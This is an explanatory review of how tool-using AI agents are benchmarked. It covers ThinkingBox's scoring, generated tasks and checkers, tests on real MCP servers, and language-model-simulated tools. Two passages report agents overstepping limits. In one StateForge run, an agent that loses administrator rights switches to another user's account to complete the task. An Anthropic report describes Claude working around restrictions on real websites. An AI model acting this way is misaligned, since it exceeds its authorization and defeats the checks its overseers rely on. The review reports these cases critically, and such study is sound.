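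Averaging the four checks would give this attempt 75%. It would also give 25% to an agent that did nothing, because that agent would leave the toaster alone. Multiplying the checks gives both attempts 0. A developer can still look at the separate results, and here *c*₃ would show that the agent changed something it shouldn't have, but not at which step.

ThinkingBox covers all four conditions with one comparison. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for the final database and for the correct one. If the hashes differ, it lists the fields that do not match.

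Exact comparison is awkward when agents write in their own words. In Microsoft's illustration of the quiet-room test, the booking must contain the text "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". Li and colleagues print a successful run for a booking with the same reference number, in which GPT-5.4 wrote only "quiet room". It also wrote its own description for the support ticket, which is very unlikely to have matched a stored text word for word. The real test must therefore be more lenient about wording than the illustration. The builders of such a test have to decide which fields must match exactly, and if they choose wrongly, the test will fail good work or pass bad work.

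For 30 tasks, half at the hotel company and half at the bank, GPT-5.4-mini also checks the agent's final message by answering a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the reply makes clear that the quiet room is not guaranteed. Li and colleagues added these questions only where the database could not show whether the agent had met an essential requirement.

On the other 477 tasks, the final message does not affect the score, so an agent that makes the right changes but describes them wrongly can still pass. Li and colleagues accept this because a language model's judgments vary, and they wanted the same records to always produce the same main score.

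### Scores on a single attempt

The table describes the five domains and gives the percentage of attempts that passed. The last column is an average over 14 models, excluding those Microsoft trained on similar tasks.

| Domain | Tasks | Database rows | Tools | Words of policy | Actions per task | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 98 | 86 | 33 | 945 | 4.4 | 80.71 | 76.33 | 58.81 |
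| Hotels | 104 | 98 | 38 | 3,684 | 8.8 | 49.95 | 68.12 | 39.59 |
| Car insurance | 100 | 72 | 33 | 2,471 | 4.7 | 65.80 | 62.65 | 33.18 |
| Bank IT | 104 | 151 | 32 | 3,392 | 6.7 | 70.62 | 65.34 | 37.41 |
| Consulting IT and HR | 101 | 231 | 27 | 1,747 | 5.8 | 66.19 | 54.60 | 36.21 |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 66.50%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 65.36%. The standard errors are 1.9 and 1.6 points, so the two are effectively tied. Success on all 20 attempts at a task is considerably rarer. At the low end, MiniMax-M2.5 passed 19 of its 10,140 attempts.

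Performance varies widely between domains, which the overall scores don't show. On hotel bookings, GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 5 by 18 points, a gap too large to be chance. The older Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.62% of its retail attempts but 8.30% of its insurance attempts. A hotel company that chose an agent by its overall score, or by its retail score, could easily choose the wrong one.

Retail is the easiest domain for most models. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because models are more familiar with the routines of online shopping. Retail also has by far the shortest policy, which may matter just as much, and five domains are too few to separate the two explanations. The number of actions does not explain the pattern, since insurance tasks require almost as few actions as retail tasks and have the lowest average score.

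ThinkingBox also separates models that score similarly on simpler tests. Li and colleagues gave eight of the models HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems. The models scored between 90.73% and 95.24% on HumanEval+, but between 19.31% and 66.50% on ThinkingBox. The range is narrower on HumanEval+ partly because the test is nearly solved, which leaves little room for differences. But o3-pro was only 3 points behind GPT-5.4 at programming and 46 points behind it at office work, so a test of short programs would have been a poor guide to which agent could do the job.

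A company can afford to run the test. At list prices from September 2026, Li and colleagues estimate that all 10,140 attempts cost $870 with GPT-5.4 and $3,206 with Claude Opus 5, excluding the cost of the simulated user and the judge.

### What the approach costs

Most of the work is in building the simulated workplace. Someone has to write the tools, the linked records, the policy and the correct outcome of every task, then repeat the process for each new industry. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey of such environments, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, that building them by hand takes a lot of resources and covers a limited range of situations. ThinkingBox covers five kinds of office, so a hospital or a law firm would learn little from its scores.

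Microsoft keeps the software that runs the tests separate from the tasks and publishes both, so a company can add its own tools, records and checks without building the test software. The company still has to write the domain. Barres and colleagues reduced that work for τ²-bench by having language models draft the telecom desk's tools, records and policy, which people then corrected.

The databases are also small. ThinkingBox's have between 72 and 231 rows spread over 14 to 30 tables, or roughly four to eight rows per table. τ-bench's shop has 500 customers and 1,000 orders, far fewer than a real shop. With so few rows in ThinkingBox, an agent will seldom have to choose among dozens of customers with similar names or narrow down a search that returns too much, so finding the right record is probably easier than it would be at work. Li and colleagues put the difficulty in the links between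 records and the rules that apply to them. Even the best model fails a third of the time, which suggests that they succeeded, but the scores do not show how an agent would cope with a million rows.

ThinkingBox's simulated customers are also easy to deal with: they keep to one goal, stay patient and are meant never to misremember a booking number. Li and colleagues designed them this way so that every agent faces the same kind of customer and differences in score come from the agents. They acknowledge that the scores therefore only measure how agents perform with cooperative customers. How closely simulated users resemble real ones is a separate dispute.

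The most serious risk is that the stored records may be wrong, or may reflect only one reading of the policy, so that the agent is marked down for an error in the benchmark. Princeton's *Benchmark* page reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench have known faults in their grading or description. In some, the stored answer cancels a flight that the policy forbids cancelling, or issues a compensation certificate without the required conditions, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. Princeton now offers a version with only the other 26 tasks. According to *MAD-OPD*, the latest release of τ²-bench includes more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks.

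Li and colleagues tried to avoid this by reviewing every task by hand and revising or removing any whose policy supported conflicting outcomes. A reader may still question individual verdicts. In the missing-parcel task, the agent fails because it never puts the ticket on hold, which the policy requires while the carrier investigates. But the customer asked only for an update, and a reasonable employee might have thought her question was answered.

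The filtering leaves every ThinkingBox task with exactly one correct final state, though the agent can choose how to reach it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes work with several defensible resolutions. For example, a hotel manager who hears a complaint about noise might reasonably offer a partial refund, a voucher or a better room next time. A test with one stored outcome would have to mark two of these wrong or leave the complaint out.

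## The case for generating tasks, tools and records with language models

Much of the work of building a simulated workplace is writing, and language models can do most of it. A model can program the tools, fill in the records, invent the customers' requests and write the checks. Supporters of generation argue that hand-built tests cover too little work. ThinkingBox has five offices and AppWorld has nine apps, while *Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, describes 1,978 generated environments with 19,822 tools.

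Hand-built tests also become less useful as leading models approach full marks. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 278 new tasks for the three service desks of τ²-Bench. Gemini-3-Flash scored between 82% and 94% on the original tasks, but between 28% and 61% on the new ones. They conclude that high scores on existing tests often don't reflect robust ability. However, they also made the simulated customers vaguer and less cooperative, and added decoy records such as a fully booked flight on the right route, so the new tasks would be harder even for a model that had never seen the old ones.

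A generator can also produce cases that a human author would miss. People usually write a story first and then work out which tools it needs, so they tend to reuse the same tool combinations. Keren and colleagues chose the sequences of tools first and had a model write stories around them, which more than doubled the number of different combinations. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) searches a company's policy for rules that no existing task uses and generates tasks about them. Its banking policy fills 698 documents, so a person would struggle to do this by hand.

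Generated tasks can be new to every model, because an evaluator can create them just before each test. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that modern models have already seen many public collections of agent tasks in training. Generating tasks also costs little. Lyu and colleagues used about 25,000 tokens per task, or 2.5 cents at an illustrative price of a dollar per million tokens. That is a low estimate for the approach as a whole, because they use a language model to simulate the tools instead of programming them.

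Researchers built most of these generators to train agents, and a method that produces useful practice tasks doesn't always produce a fair test.

### Writing a simulated workplace as code

SynthAPI, a generator from Apple, writes a workplace as ordinary Python code. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, describe the process, in which one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, does all the writing:

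1. **App description.** The model names an app, such as a shop, and lists what a user can do in it, such as return an item or apply a promotional code.
2. **Database schema.** From that list, the model writes a file that defines every kind of record. A shop needs products, stock, users, addresses, carts and orders.
3. **Tools.** The model writes functions that read and change those records. They can reach the database only through four basic operations (create, read, update and delete), so the system can log every change.
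4. **Requests.** The pipeline picks a few items from the list of things a user can do, and the model writes short requests that involve them. It sees earlier requests so that it doesn't repeat them.
5. **Checker.** For each request, the model writes a program that reads the starting and final records and returns pass or fail.
6. **Starting records.** The model creates the records that the task needs, then adds batches of distractors, such as similar products or old orders.
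7. **Reference solution.** The model writes a program that completes the request with the same tools the agent will have.

A final filter runs the checker twice. If *v* is the checker, Db⁰ the starting records and π* the reference solution, the pipeline keeps a task only if:

*v*(Db⁰) = 0 and *v*(Exec(π*, Db⁰)) = 1

In words, the checker must fail an agent that does nothing and pass the reference solution.

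Szot and colleagues generated 64 apps this way, with 10,472 tools in total. The median app has 144 tools, several times as many as a ThinkingBox office has. The agent has to look up which tools exist and read their documentation.

The tasks are simpler than the apps. Each one stays within a single app and states the whole goal in a sentence or two, and the agent has no simulated user to question. The prompt specifies that difficulty should come from one constraint or decision instead of a long list of steps. Successful attempts used a median of eight different tools.

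### Two ways to write a task

*Agent-World* describes two methods for writing harder tasks. One starts with a path through a tool-dependency graph, like the one behind TRAJECT-Bench's sequential queries. Agent-World generates both the graph and the path automatically. A language model gives each pair of tools a weight:

- **3 (strong dependency):** the second tool can't run without the first tool's output.
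- **2 (weak dependency):** the first tool can supply the input, but the agent could also get it elsewhere.
- **1 (independent):** nothing passes between the tools. These links keep the path from reaching a dead end.

A program then takes a random walk through the graph, favouring links with higher weights, and fills in each call's arguments from earlier results or from the database. A language model removes redundant calls and drafts a request that mentions no tools. The system executes the calls, and the model revises the request to fit the results and writes the stored answer and a list of scoring criteria.

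A path can't express "if" or "for each", so in the other method the model writes a demanding request and then a Python program that fulfils it with loops, conditions and totals. For example, the request might be to refund every hotel guest who had no hot water on Friday, except those who have already accepted a voucher. The model debugs the program until it runs, stores its result as the answer, and writes a second program to check an agent's work.

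A path runs before the model writes the final request, so the calls work, but the request may not describe exactly what they did. The other method produces a program after the request, and that program may run without errors but not do what was requested.

Random walks can also produce chains of calls that nobody would want. Keren and colleagues have a language model judge whether each sampled sequence could solve a realistic problem, and their sampler learns to avoid patterns such as changing a reservation after cancelling it. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSpace*, rely less on a model's judgment. They take the links from records of agents at work, many of them on real services, and add a link only when one of three things happened between adjacent calls:

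- The second call used a value that the first returned.
- The second call read or changed an object that the first had changed.
- The first call failed, and the agent succeeded with another tool.

The program executes each call during the walk. If a call fails, it restores the previous records and tries another link. Agents trained on tasks from this graph scored 45.8% on AutomationBench, a test of office automation, compared with 37.8% when a language model had judged the links. This result concerns training rather than evaluation, but it gives some reason to distrust links that merely look plausible.

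### A worked example with four tools

Suppose an invented hotel has four tools. The first finds a customer by email address, and the second lists that customer's bookings. The third finds free rooms of a given type on a given date, and the fourth moves a booking to another room. Customers never see the hotel's internal customer and booking numbers. The dependency graph then looks like this:

| From | To | What passes between them | Weight |
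|---|---|---|---|
| find_customer | list_bookings | Customer number | 3 |
| list_bookings | change_room | Booking number | 3 |
| list_bookings | find_rooms | Date of the stay | 2 |
| find_rooms | change_room | Room number | 2 |
| Any other pair | | Nothing | 1 |

The walk starts at find_customer. If it never returns to a tool it has used and the chance of each step is proportional to its weight, it goes to list_bookings with probability 3/5, because the three available links have weights 3, 1 and 1. From there it goes to find_rooms with probability 2/5. Only change_room then remains, so the whole path has a probability of 3/5 × 2/5 = 24%.

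If the walk had gone straight from list_bookings to change_room, the customer would have had to supply the room number. The request would then have been "Please move me to room 310", which needs no search.

The program now creates a customer, Ana, with one booking, and executes the path:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| find_customer(ana@example.com) | Customer C7 |
| list_bookings(C7) | Booking B12: 14 May, room 204 |
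| find_rooms(14 May, sea view) | Room 310 |
| change_room(B12, 310) | Room changed |

A language model turns this into a request: "Could I move to a room with a sea view? My email address is ana@example.com." The check comes from comparing the records before and after the path ran. Booking B12 must have moved from room 204 to room 310, with everything else unchanged.

### Making a task test planning

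Ana's task needs four calls in a fairly obvious order. A generator can make it test planning in several ways:

| Addition | Ana's task | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Longer chain | The new room costs more, and Ana has a voucher | Work out the difference, apply the voucher and charge the rest |
| Branch | Ana wants a sea view if one is free, otherwise a high floor | Choose the next step after seeing the search result |
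| Hidden fact | Ana has two bookings and says which one only if asked | Ask before changing anything |
| Changing goal | After the move, Ana decides she preferred her old room | Undo the change and any charge |
| Tool failure | The call to change the room times out | Find out whether the change went through before trying again |
| Refusal | The policy forbids changes on the day of arrival, and Ana arrives today | Refuse and leave the booking alone |

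Longer chains are the easiest to generate, because the program only has to extend its walk. Dong and colleagues used longer walks across more services to make harder versions of two existing tests. On the original AutomationBench, different models averaged 27 to 44 tool calls per task. On the harder version they averaged 56 to 61, and Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 59.2% to 26.3%. But a long chain takes little planning if each result clearly provides the next input. To avoid this, *Agent-World*'s generator also follows weak and independent links more often, so that the agent has to work out the order from the goal.

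Testing each branch of a task requires more than one set of records. If a sea-view room is always available, an agent that ignores Ana's second choice will still pass. SynthAPI can keep a request the same while changing the starting records, so an evaluator could run Ana's request once with a sea-view room available and once without.

Lyu and colleagues hide facts by starting with a fully specified task and moving the important details into the simulated user's private notes. For instance, the agent learns only that a shop's checkout page is returning errors again, while the user knows that a new version has just gone live but mentions it only when asked. Some tasks also forbid an action, such as restarting the system during a database repair, so the agent has to plan around the restriction.

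*StateForge* (Fei, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of expected changes for three versions of the same task. In the direct version, the agent receives the whole goal at the start. In the progressive version, a program reveals the goal in stages, each only when the records exactly match the previous stage's target. In one run printed in the paper, a user who has asked for an audit of hotel records tells the agent to cast votes on six reviews. After the agent votes, the user asks it to cancel any pending bookings suitable for cleanup. The agent checks two bookings and cancels them, and the final records still contain the six votes.

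Gradual disclosure tests whether an agent can add to its plan without undoing earlier work. In StateForge, an agent that makes a mistake in the first stage never sees the second, so its handling of the later request goes untested. StateForge also doesn't test how an agent responds when a user changes their mind, because each stage preserves what earlier stages achieved. SENTINEL's simulated customers can change their minds, insist on something they aren't entitled to, or withhold the detail that decides the case.

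In StateForge's recovery version, a program disrupts the work partway through, for example by overwriting a finished update, and the agent must still reach the original target. During another hotel audit, the program demotes the account the agent is using from administrator to customer, just before the agent needs administrator rights. After the system refuses its first two attempts, the agent looks up other users' roles, switches to a different account and eventually completes the request.

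The attempt counts as a success because the final records match. At a real company, using someone else's account after losing permission could be a serious breach, and the right response might be to stop and report the problem. Fei and colleagues warn that matching records don't prove that an action was authorized. A generator that injects failures therefore has to specify which ways of recovering are acceptable.

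Refusals are hard to generate from a path because every path involves some action, and StateForge discards candidates that leave the records unchanged. Wang and colleagues start from the policy instead. Their generator finds the rules that govern a situation, creates a customer and records to which those rules apply, and derives the correct actions from them. In one of their banking examples, a customer has locked a debit card by entering the wrong PIN and asks the agent to unlock it. The agent must refuse to unlock it, close the card and order a replacement.

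### How bad tasks pass quality checks

Running the reference solution shows that someone with the right information can complete the task. It catches missing records, wrong arguments and broken tools. A task can pass this check and still have several correct answers. If rooms 310 and 311 both have sea views and are free, the reference solution might choose 310, and an agent that chose 311 would fail. The solution can also use information that the agent can't get. SynthAPI's model writes the solution with access to the whole database, so the solution may include a product number that no tool returns.

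A separately written checker may also be wrong. Suppose the request is to buy a red mug and the checker only tests whether a new order exists. SynthAPI's filter would keep this checker because it fails an agent that does nothing and passes the reference solution. But the checker would also pass an agent that bought a blue mug.

Model-written checkers more often reject good solutions than accept bad ones. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks from existing tests, then ran the checkers on thousands of good and bad solutions. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79% to 96% of the bad solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the good ones. Checkers written by the strongest model, GPT-6-astra, accepted 67% of the good solutions. In one banking task, its checker rejected all nine correct solutions because its list of permitted tools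 left out a harmless lookup.

SynthAPI's filter would catch the worst of these checkers, those that reject every solution, because they would reject the reference solution too. Such checkers produced about nine in ten of the wrongful rejections in the records Yin and colleagues analysed in detail. The filter would miss a checker that accepts the reference solution but rejects every other route. It also fails when the same model writes the checker and the solution and makes the same error in interpreting the request both times.

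Some generators therefore test whether the expected result follows from the request. In StateForge's audit, the expected changes must include every change the user asks for, and any other expected change must be a necessary consequence of the request. This should catch the problem with rooms 310 and 311, because Ana's request gives no reason to expect one room over the other.

The audit can miss steps that cancel out. In one of StateForge's hotel tasks, the agent must remove an amenity from a hotel's record and then restore it. An agent that skipped both steps would leave the same records, unless the system also stored something like a timestamp.

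Another test of the request is whether an agent can complete the task from it. Keren and colleagues give a trial agent the correct calls in a shuffled order, with some arguments blanked out, and keep the task only if the agent succeeds. The agent still has to get missing details from the simulated user, but the hints could let it succeed even when the request is incomplete. For example, if the customer never asks for a compensation certificate, the trial agent can still see from the list of calls that it should send one.

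*Agent-World*'s generator gives the trial agent no hints and keeps a task if at least two of five attempts succeed. This removes many impossible tasks, but also valid ones that are too hard for the trial agent. A wrong answer can still pass if the trial agent makes the same mistake as the model that wrote it. A stronger model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, solved most of the finished tasks only once in ten attempts. *Agent-World* treats this as a sign of difficulty, but faulty answers would also lower the scores.

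A language model can also judge each task. Wang and colleagues' judge reads the full policy and rejects a task unless the rules allow exactly one outcome and the simulated user has all the necessary information. A judge like this can catch a contradiction that no program checks for, but it may miss the same errors as the generator. In *AutoSciBench* (2026), which generates tests for scientific agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both rated generated tasks above human-made ones on average. The same two models had written the generated tasks, so their ratings are weak evidence that those tasks are better.

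People still find many faults after the automatic checks. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test with emotional customers, replayed its reference solutions, then reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and corrected 101 of them (17%). *SkillGenBench* (2026) inspected 678 candidates that had passed automatic checks and accepted only 187 (28%). Its criteria included clarity and leaked answers as well as correctness, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

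Human review is less reliable when reviewers have little time for each task. Three experts with doctoral-level training reviewed the harder tests that Dong and colleagues generated, and a task needed approval from two of them. They agreed with one another 93% of the time. But each expert reviewed every candidate within two days, and the finished tests contain 398 tasks. Even if they had rejected none, working eight hours a day would have given each expert less than two and a half minutes per task, including its checking program. Agents needed dozens of calls to attempt most of these tasks, so a reviewer could hardly have traced each solution in that time.

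Hand-built tests have faults too. Before their experiment, Yin and colleagues examined 267 tasks from established tests and excluded 45 because of confirmed defects. Most of the 45 came from one test, whose software counted skipped checks as passes. But generation can produce faulty tasks faster than people can review them.

These checks mostly concern whether a task is correct. Li and colleagues note in their survey of agent environments that researchers have studied correctness much more than the variety or realism of generated environments.

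### Tasks from formal planning domains

An evaluator can avoid many of these errors by generating tasks from a formal description. A description in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation in planning research, lists the conditions under which each action is possible and what the action changes. Moving a hotel guest, for example, might require that the new room is free, and would free the old room. A program can then compute exactly whether an action is possible or a plan reaches its goal.

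*ACPBench* (2024) uses PDDL descriptions of 13 domains to generate yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The questions cover seven kinds of reasoning, such as whether an action is possible in a given situation and whether a sequence of actions is a valid plan. A wrong answer points to a specific weakness, which is harder to find in a long conversation with a customer. But the model only answers questions about plans. It doesn't call tools, read error messages or discover halfway through that a record is missing, so a high score doesn't show that it could carry out a plan.

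FuncBenchGen, the generator in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025), produces function-calling tasks with exact answers. It creates a dependency graph at test time and turns each node into a function. The evaluator sets the number of functions, the length of the dependencies and the number of irrelevant functions. The functions have random names such as "func_yep", so a model can't have memorised them. But the model also can't use ordinary knowledge, such as the fact that a refund requires a payment, which an agent at work would use all the time.

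*MANTRA* (2026) applies formal methods to more realistic material. It generates 285 tasks in six domains, five of them based on real procedural manuals, and validates the tests with a logical constraint solver. The solver can detect contradictions between constraints, but not whether the constraints express what the manual's author meant. The researchers inspected all the automatically validated cases and removed a few.

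### Using training pipelines for evaluation

MANTRA, ACPBench, FuncBenchGen, and the generator by Keren and colleagues were designed for evaluation. SynthAPI, Agent-World, StateForge, SENTINEL, and the system by Lyu and colleagues produce training tasks. ToolSpace also produces training tasks, but its developers used it to make their two harder tests as well.

An evaluator can reuse most of the components: tools written as code, records that reset, dependency graphs, and expected results from executed solutions. The filters need more care. Agent-World, for example, keeps a tool if it passes more than half of its unit tests. An agent may still learn something useful from practising with a few faulty tools, but in a test, a faulty tool can cause every agent that needs it to fail.

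Training pipelines also select tasks to suit the model being trained. For one stage of training, Dong and colleagues kept only tasks that their 35-billion-parameter model had solved once or twice in 16 attempts. These tasks are useful for training that model, but a test built from them would underrate it relative to other models, because they were chosen for its failures.

SynthAPI's scaling study also measures the value of training data. Szot and colleagues generated 458,752 tasks and trained 849 models on different selections of them. They tested the models on AppWorld and on 100 new SynthAPI tasks from four apps that the models hadn't seen. Models trained on a few hundred tasks learned most when the tasks came from only eight apps, while those trained on 4,096 or more learned most from 64 apps. A formula based on the mix of apps, tasks and records predicted the scores of the largest training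 runs with an average error of 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.17 for a formula based only on the number of tasks.

These results help a developer decide what to generate for training. They don't show that the checkers grade correctly, that the tasks resemble real work, or that a good test needs 64 apps.

In the study, the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-27B was trained on a well-chosen selection of SynthAPI's tasks. Its pass rate then rose 13 points on AppWorld's harder tasks, which other people had built (from 61.5% to 74.1%), and 48 points on new SynthAPI tasks (from 20% to 68%). The larger gain may partly reflect the lower starting score, but part of it is probably due to familiarity with how SynthAPI's apps and requests are written. An evaluator who uses a public generator therefore has to find out which models were trained on its output, even if every task in the test is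 new.

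## The case for real tools, and how faithful simulated tools are

An invented tool behaves as the person or language model that wrote it expected. Real services are less predictable. They limit how many requests a customer can send, return long lists one page at a time, fail for a few seconds, and change the format of their replies after an update. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, argue that invented tools leave out these difficulties by design. A company's agent will face them from the start, so supporters of real tools want to test it on the services it will use.

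Even careful developers of simulated tools can't easily close this gap, because they often don't know what they are leaving out. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool's documentation often omits implicit constraints and how the tool handles errors. Anyone who builds a copy from the documentation has to guess at both.

Invented tools also tend to be simple. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the tools in three existing training collections. In each, more than 75% of the tools only looked things up. But one of the three collections came from real services, so choosing real tools does not guarantee realistic work. Its collectors had gathered mostly lookup tools because tools that change records usually require registration or an account.

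Companies that already use agents seem to trust people more than automatic tests. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which surveyed 306 practitioners and examined 20 cases in detail, found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. It also found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Human review is practical for workflows that short. The survey doesn't establish that human reviewers find more failures than a well-built synthetic test would.

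### Tests on real MCP servers

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, runs MCP-Atlas. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks and 220 tools on 36 real MCP servers, which connect agents to services such as Wikipedia, GitHub, Slack and Google Maps. Experts spent an average of 4.6 hours writing, checking and documenting each task. The requests never name a tool. For each task, the agent gets about 15 tools and needs about four, almost always from at least two servers.

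In one task, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, plus the start date and location of their own most engaging advertising campaign. The campaigns are in a Notion database. An older model, GLM 4.5, found the paper but looked for the campaigns in a different store of notes, which held data about a construction company. It told the user it couldn't find them. GPT-5 searched Notion and found three campaigns tied for first. Tidy invented workplaces often lack this kind of overlap between tools.

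MCP-Atlas grades only the agent's final answer. Task writers split each correct answer into separate factual claims, 4.7 on average, and a language model gives the agent 1, 0.5 or 0 for each. The agent passes if its average is at least 0.75. On one task, GLM 4.5 got two of five claims right, so it scored 0.4 and failed. This method accepts any route to the answer and works well for questions, but it would not catch an agent that answered correctly and deleted a Slack message along the way.

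On Scale AI's leaderboard in late October 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest pass rate, 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8%. The margins of error are about two points, so the order is uncertain. Claude Opus 5 passed only 66.5% of its attempts in ThinkingBox, where every tool is invented. The two tests differ in their tasks and grading as well as their tools, but the comparison shows that a test with real tools isn't necessarily harder than one with invented tools.

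The failures also suggest that the tools are only part of the difficulty. Bandi and colleagues had a language model diagnose about 6,900 failed attempts by 20 models. In 63% of them, the main fault was in the agent's reasoning: it misunderstood the task, stopped too early or combined the results wrongly. Failure to recover from a tool error was the main fault in only 10%, though the true share of these failures could be higher because some agents that stopped early may have given up after an error. Even so, agents would probably have made most of these mistakes with well-built invented tools too.

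MCP-Atlas also leaves out some of the unpredictability that makes real services useful for testing. In April 2026, Scale AI added automatic handling of temporary tool errors so that a brief outage would be less likely to fail an agent. The benchmark also fills databases and document stores with fixed data and uses only questions whose answers should stay the same. These choices are sensible for comparing models fairly, but they mean that agents face real interfaces and reply formats with fewer of the random failures and changing records they would meet at work.

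*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can change records correctly, using 127 tasks across Notion, GitHub, a file system, a PostgreSQL database and a web browser. Each task starts from prepared contents, such as a GitHub project with a realistic history. When the agent finishes, a script averaging 210 lines checks the final state, and the software then restores the original contents. Evaluators can therefore combine real tools with final-state checks if they control the account and can reset it after every attempt.

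The best model in September 2025, GPT-5, completed 52.6% of MCPMark's tasks, though that figure is now well out of date. Wu and colleagues found that models generally did better with software on the evaluator's own machine than with remote services. GPT-5 completed 76% of the PostgreSQL tasks but 48% of the GitHub tasks and 42% of the Notion tasks. They suggest that developers can simulate local software easily, which gives them more training data. However, GPT-5 did worse in the browser (43%), which ran locally, than on GitHub. Each service also has its own tasks, so the Notion tasks may simply be harder.

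MCP-Bench also tests agents on real servers, with 104 tasks across 28 servers and 250 tools. It relies on a language model's overall judgment of each attempt, and Bandi and colleagues object that such judgments can depend on how wordy an answer is. Their own method reduces this problem, but its results still depend on which judge is used. When they graded every attempt with three judges, each model's pass rate varied by 2 to 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second, third or fifth depending on the judge.

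### What goes wrong with live services

Test results drift when services change. Bandi and colleagues describe their published scores as a snapshot from May 2026 and expect a few tasks to become impossible or trivially easy. They can fix the version of the server software that connects an agent to a service, but not the service itself. If a new model scores lower in November than an old one did in May, the evaluator has to rerun the old model to find out whether the new model or a change in the service caused the difference.

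Repeated attempts are also hard to run on a live service. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists access keys, usage quotas, rate limits and frequent interface changes among the obstacles, and *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds service fees. ThinkingBox gives each model 10,140 attempts, which would exhaust many quotas. Rate limits make a test more realistic, but an agent tested at a busy hour may hit them more often than one tested at night.

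Some services are hard to test on because they hold personal data. An agent that manages someone's messages needs an account with messages in it, and an evaluator can't publish a test built on a real person's account. Wang and colleagues note that Toolathlon, which tests agents on real software including Notion and email, leaves out social media and workplace chat because of such account and permission problems. Evaluators can create test accounts with invented contents, but then they are using real tools with synthetic data.

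The most serious objection to real tools is that agents can do harm with them. A mistaken call can publish private information, delete a file, send an email or place an order, and Zhang and colleagues point out that many such actions are hard to undo. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including government sites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

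Evaluators can't use live services for much of the most important work. For example, a hotel won't let an agent practise refunds on real guests, so testing refunds requires either a separate test version of the real payment system or a simulated one. Many services offer no suitable test version, so the dispute is mainly about whether simulated tools respond as real ones do.

### Tools played by a language model

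The easiest way to simulate a tool is to have a language model stand in for it. The model receives the tool's description, the agent's call and some notes on the current situation, then writes the reply the tool would have given. A developer can therefore simulate any tool that has a description, without programming it. Castellani and colleagues generated 73,883 tools this way, mainly for training.

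The simulator works in two stages. First, a program checks that the call names an existing tool and supplies the required arguments in the right format, and a language model checks subtler conditions, such as whether the end date comes after the start date. If the call is valid, the model writes a reply consistent with the notes. For example, if the notes list a flight as full, the tool should reply that no seat is available.

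To measure their simulator's accuracy, Castellani and colleagues simulated 20 tools from ACEBench, a test whose tools are ordinary programs. The simulator's replies matched the programs' replies on 151 of 161 calls, or 94%. Most mismatches arose because the simulator and the program ran checks in a different order, such as whether the user was logged in and whether the arguments were valid.

A simulator's errors add up over a long task, as an agent's do. Attempts at MCPMark's tasks take about 17 calls on average. If each reply had an independent 94% chance of being right, all 17 would be right only 35% of the time. But the errors were not independent, because six of the 20 tools produced all ten mismatches. An agent that needed one of those six would get wrong replies much more often than the average suggests, and many other agents would get none.

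Zhang and colleagues built Gecko to let an agent rehearse a task on simulated tools before using the real ones. They measured the quality of Gecko's simulated replies indirectly, using GPT-4o's attempts at multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which the official grader had already marked as successes or failures. A language model then judged the same attempts twice, once with replies from the leaderboard's own tools and once with Gecko's.

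The judge recognised 96.7% of the successful attempts with the leaderboard's tools and 91.3% with Gecko's. It recognised 87.5% of the failures in both cases. So the simulated replies caused the judge to reject about five more successful attempts in every hundred. The leaderboard's tools, which Zhang and colleagues call "real", are programs that run on invented records. Like the comparison with ACEBench, this experiment shows how well a language model imitates a program written for a test, which is probably easier to imitate than a live service.

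Gecko also checks arguments before simulating a reply. It caught every format error but only 63% to 71% of semantic errors, such as sending "Apple Inc." to a tool that requires the stock symbol AAPL. A real stock service would reject that call, so an agent tested on a simulator that accepted it would get credit for a mistake.

### When the reply is right and the records are wrong

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested the records as well as the replies. They give a language model three things: the records before the call (*s*), the call itself (*a*) and the program code of the tool (*c*). The model has to predict the tool's reply and list every change to the records. If *o* is the true reply, *s*′ the true records afterwards, and a hat marks the model's predictions, there are two scores:

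- **Reply match** is 1 if *ô* = *o*, and 0 otherwise.
- **Record match** is 1 if applying the predicted changes to *s* gives exactly *s*′, and 0 otherwise.

The true values come from running the code. The test has 400 calls from 167 synthetic environments, and each call starts from the correct records, so a mistake on one call can't affect the next. Liu and colleagues tested seven models as simulators: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5. The table gives percentages for two of them and the range for all seven.

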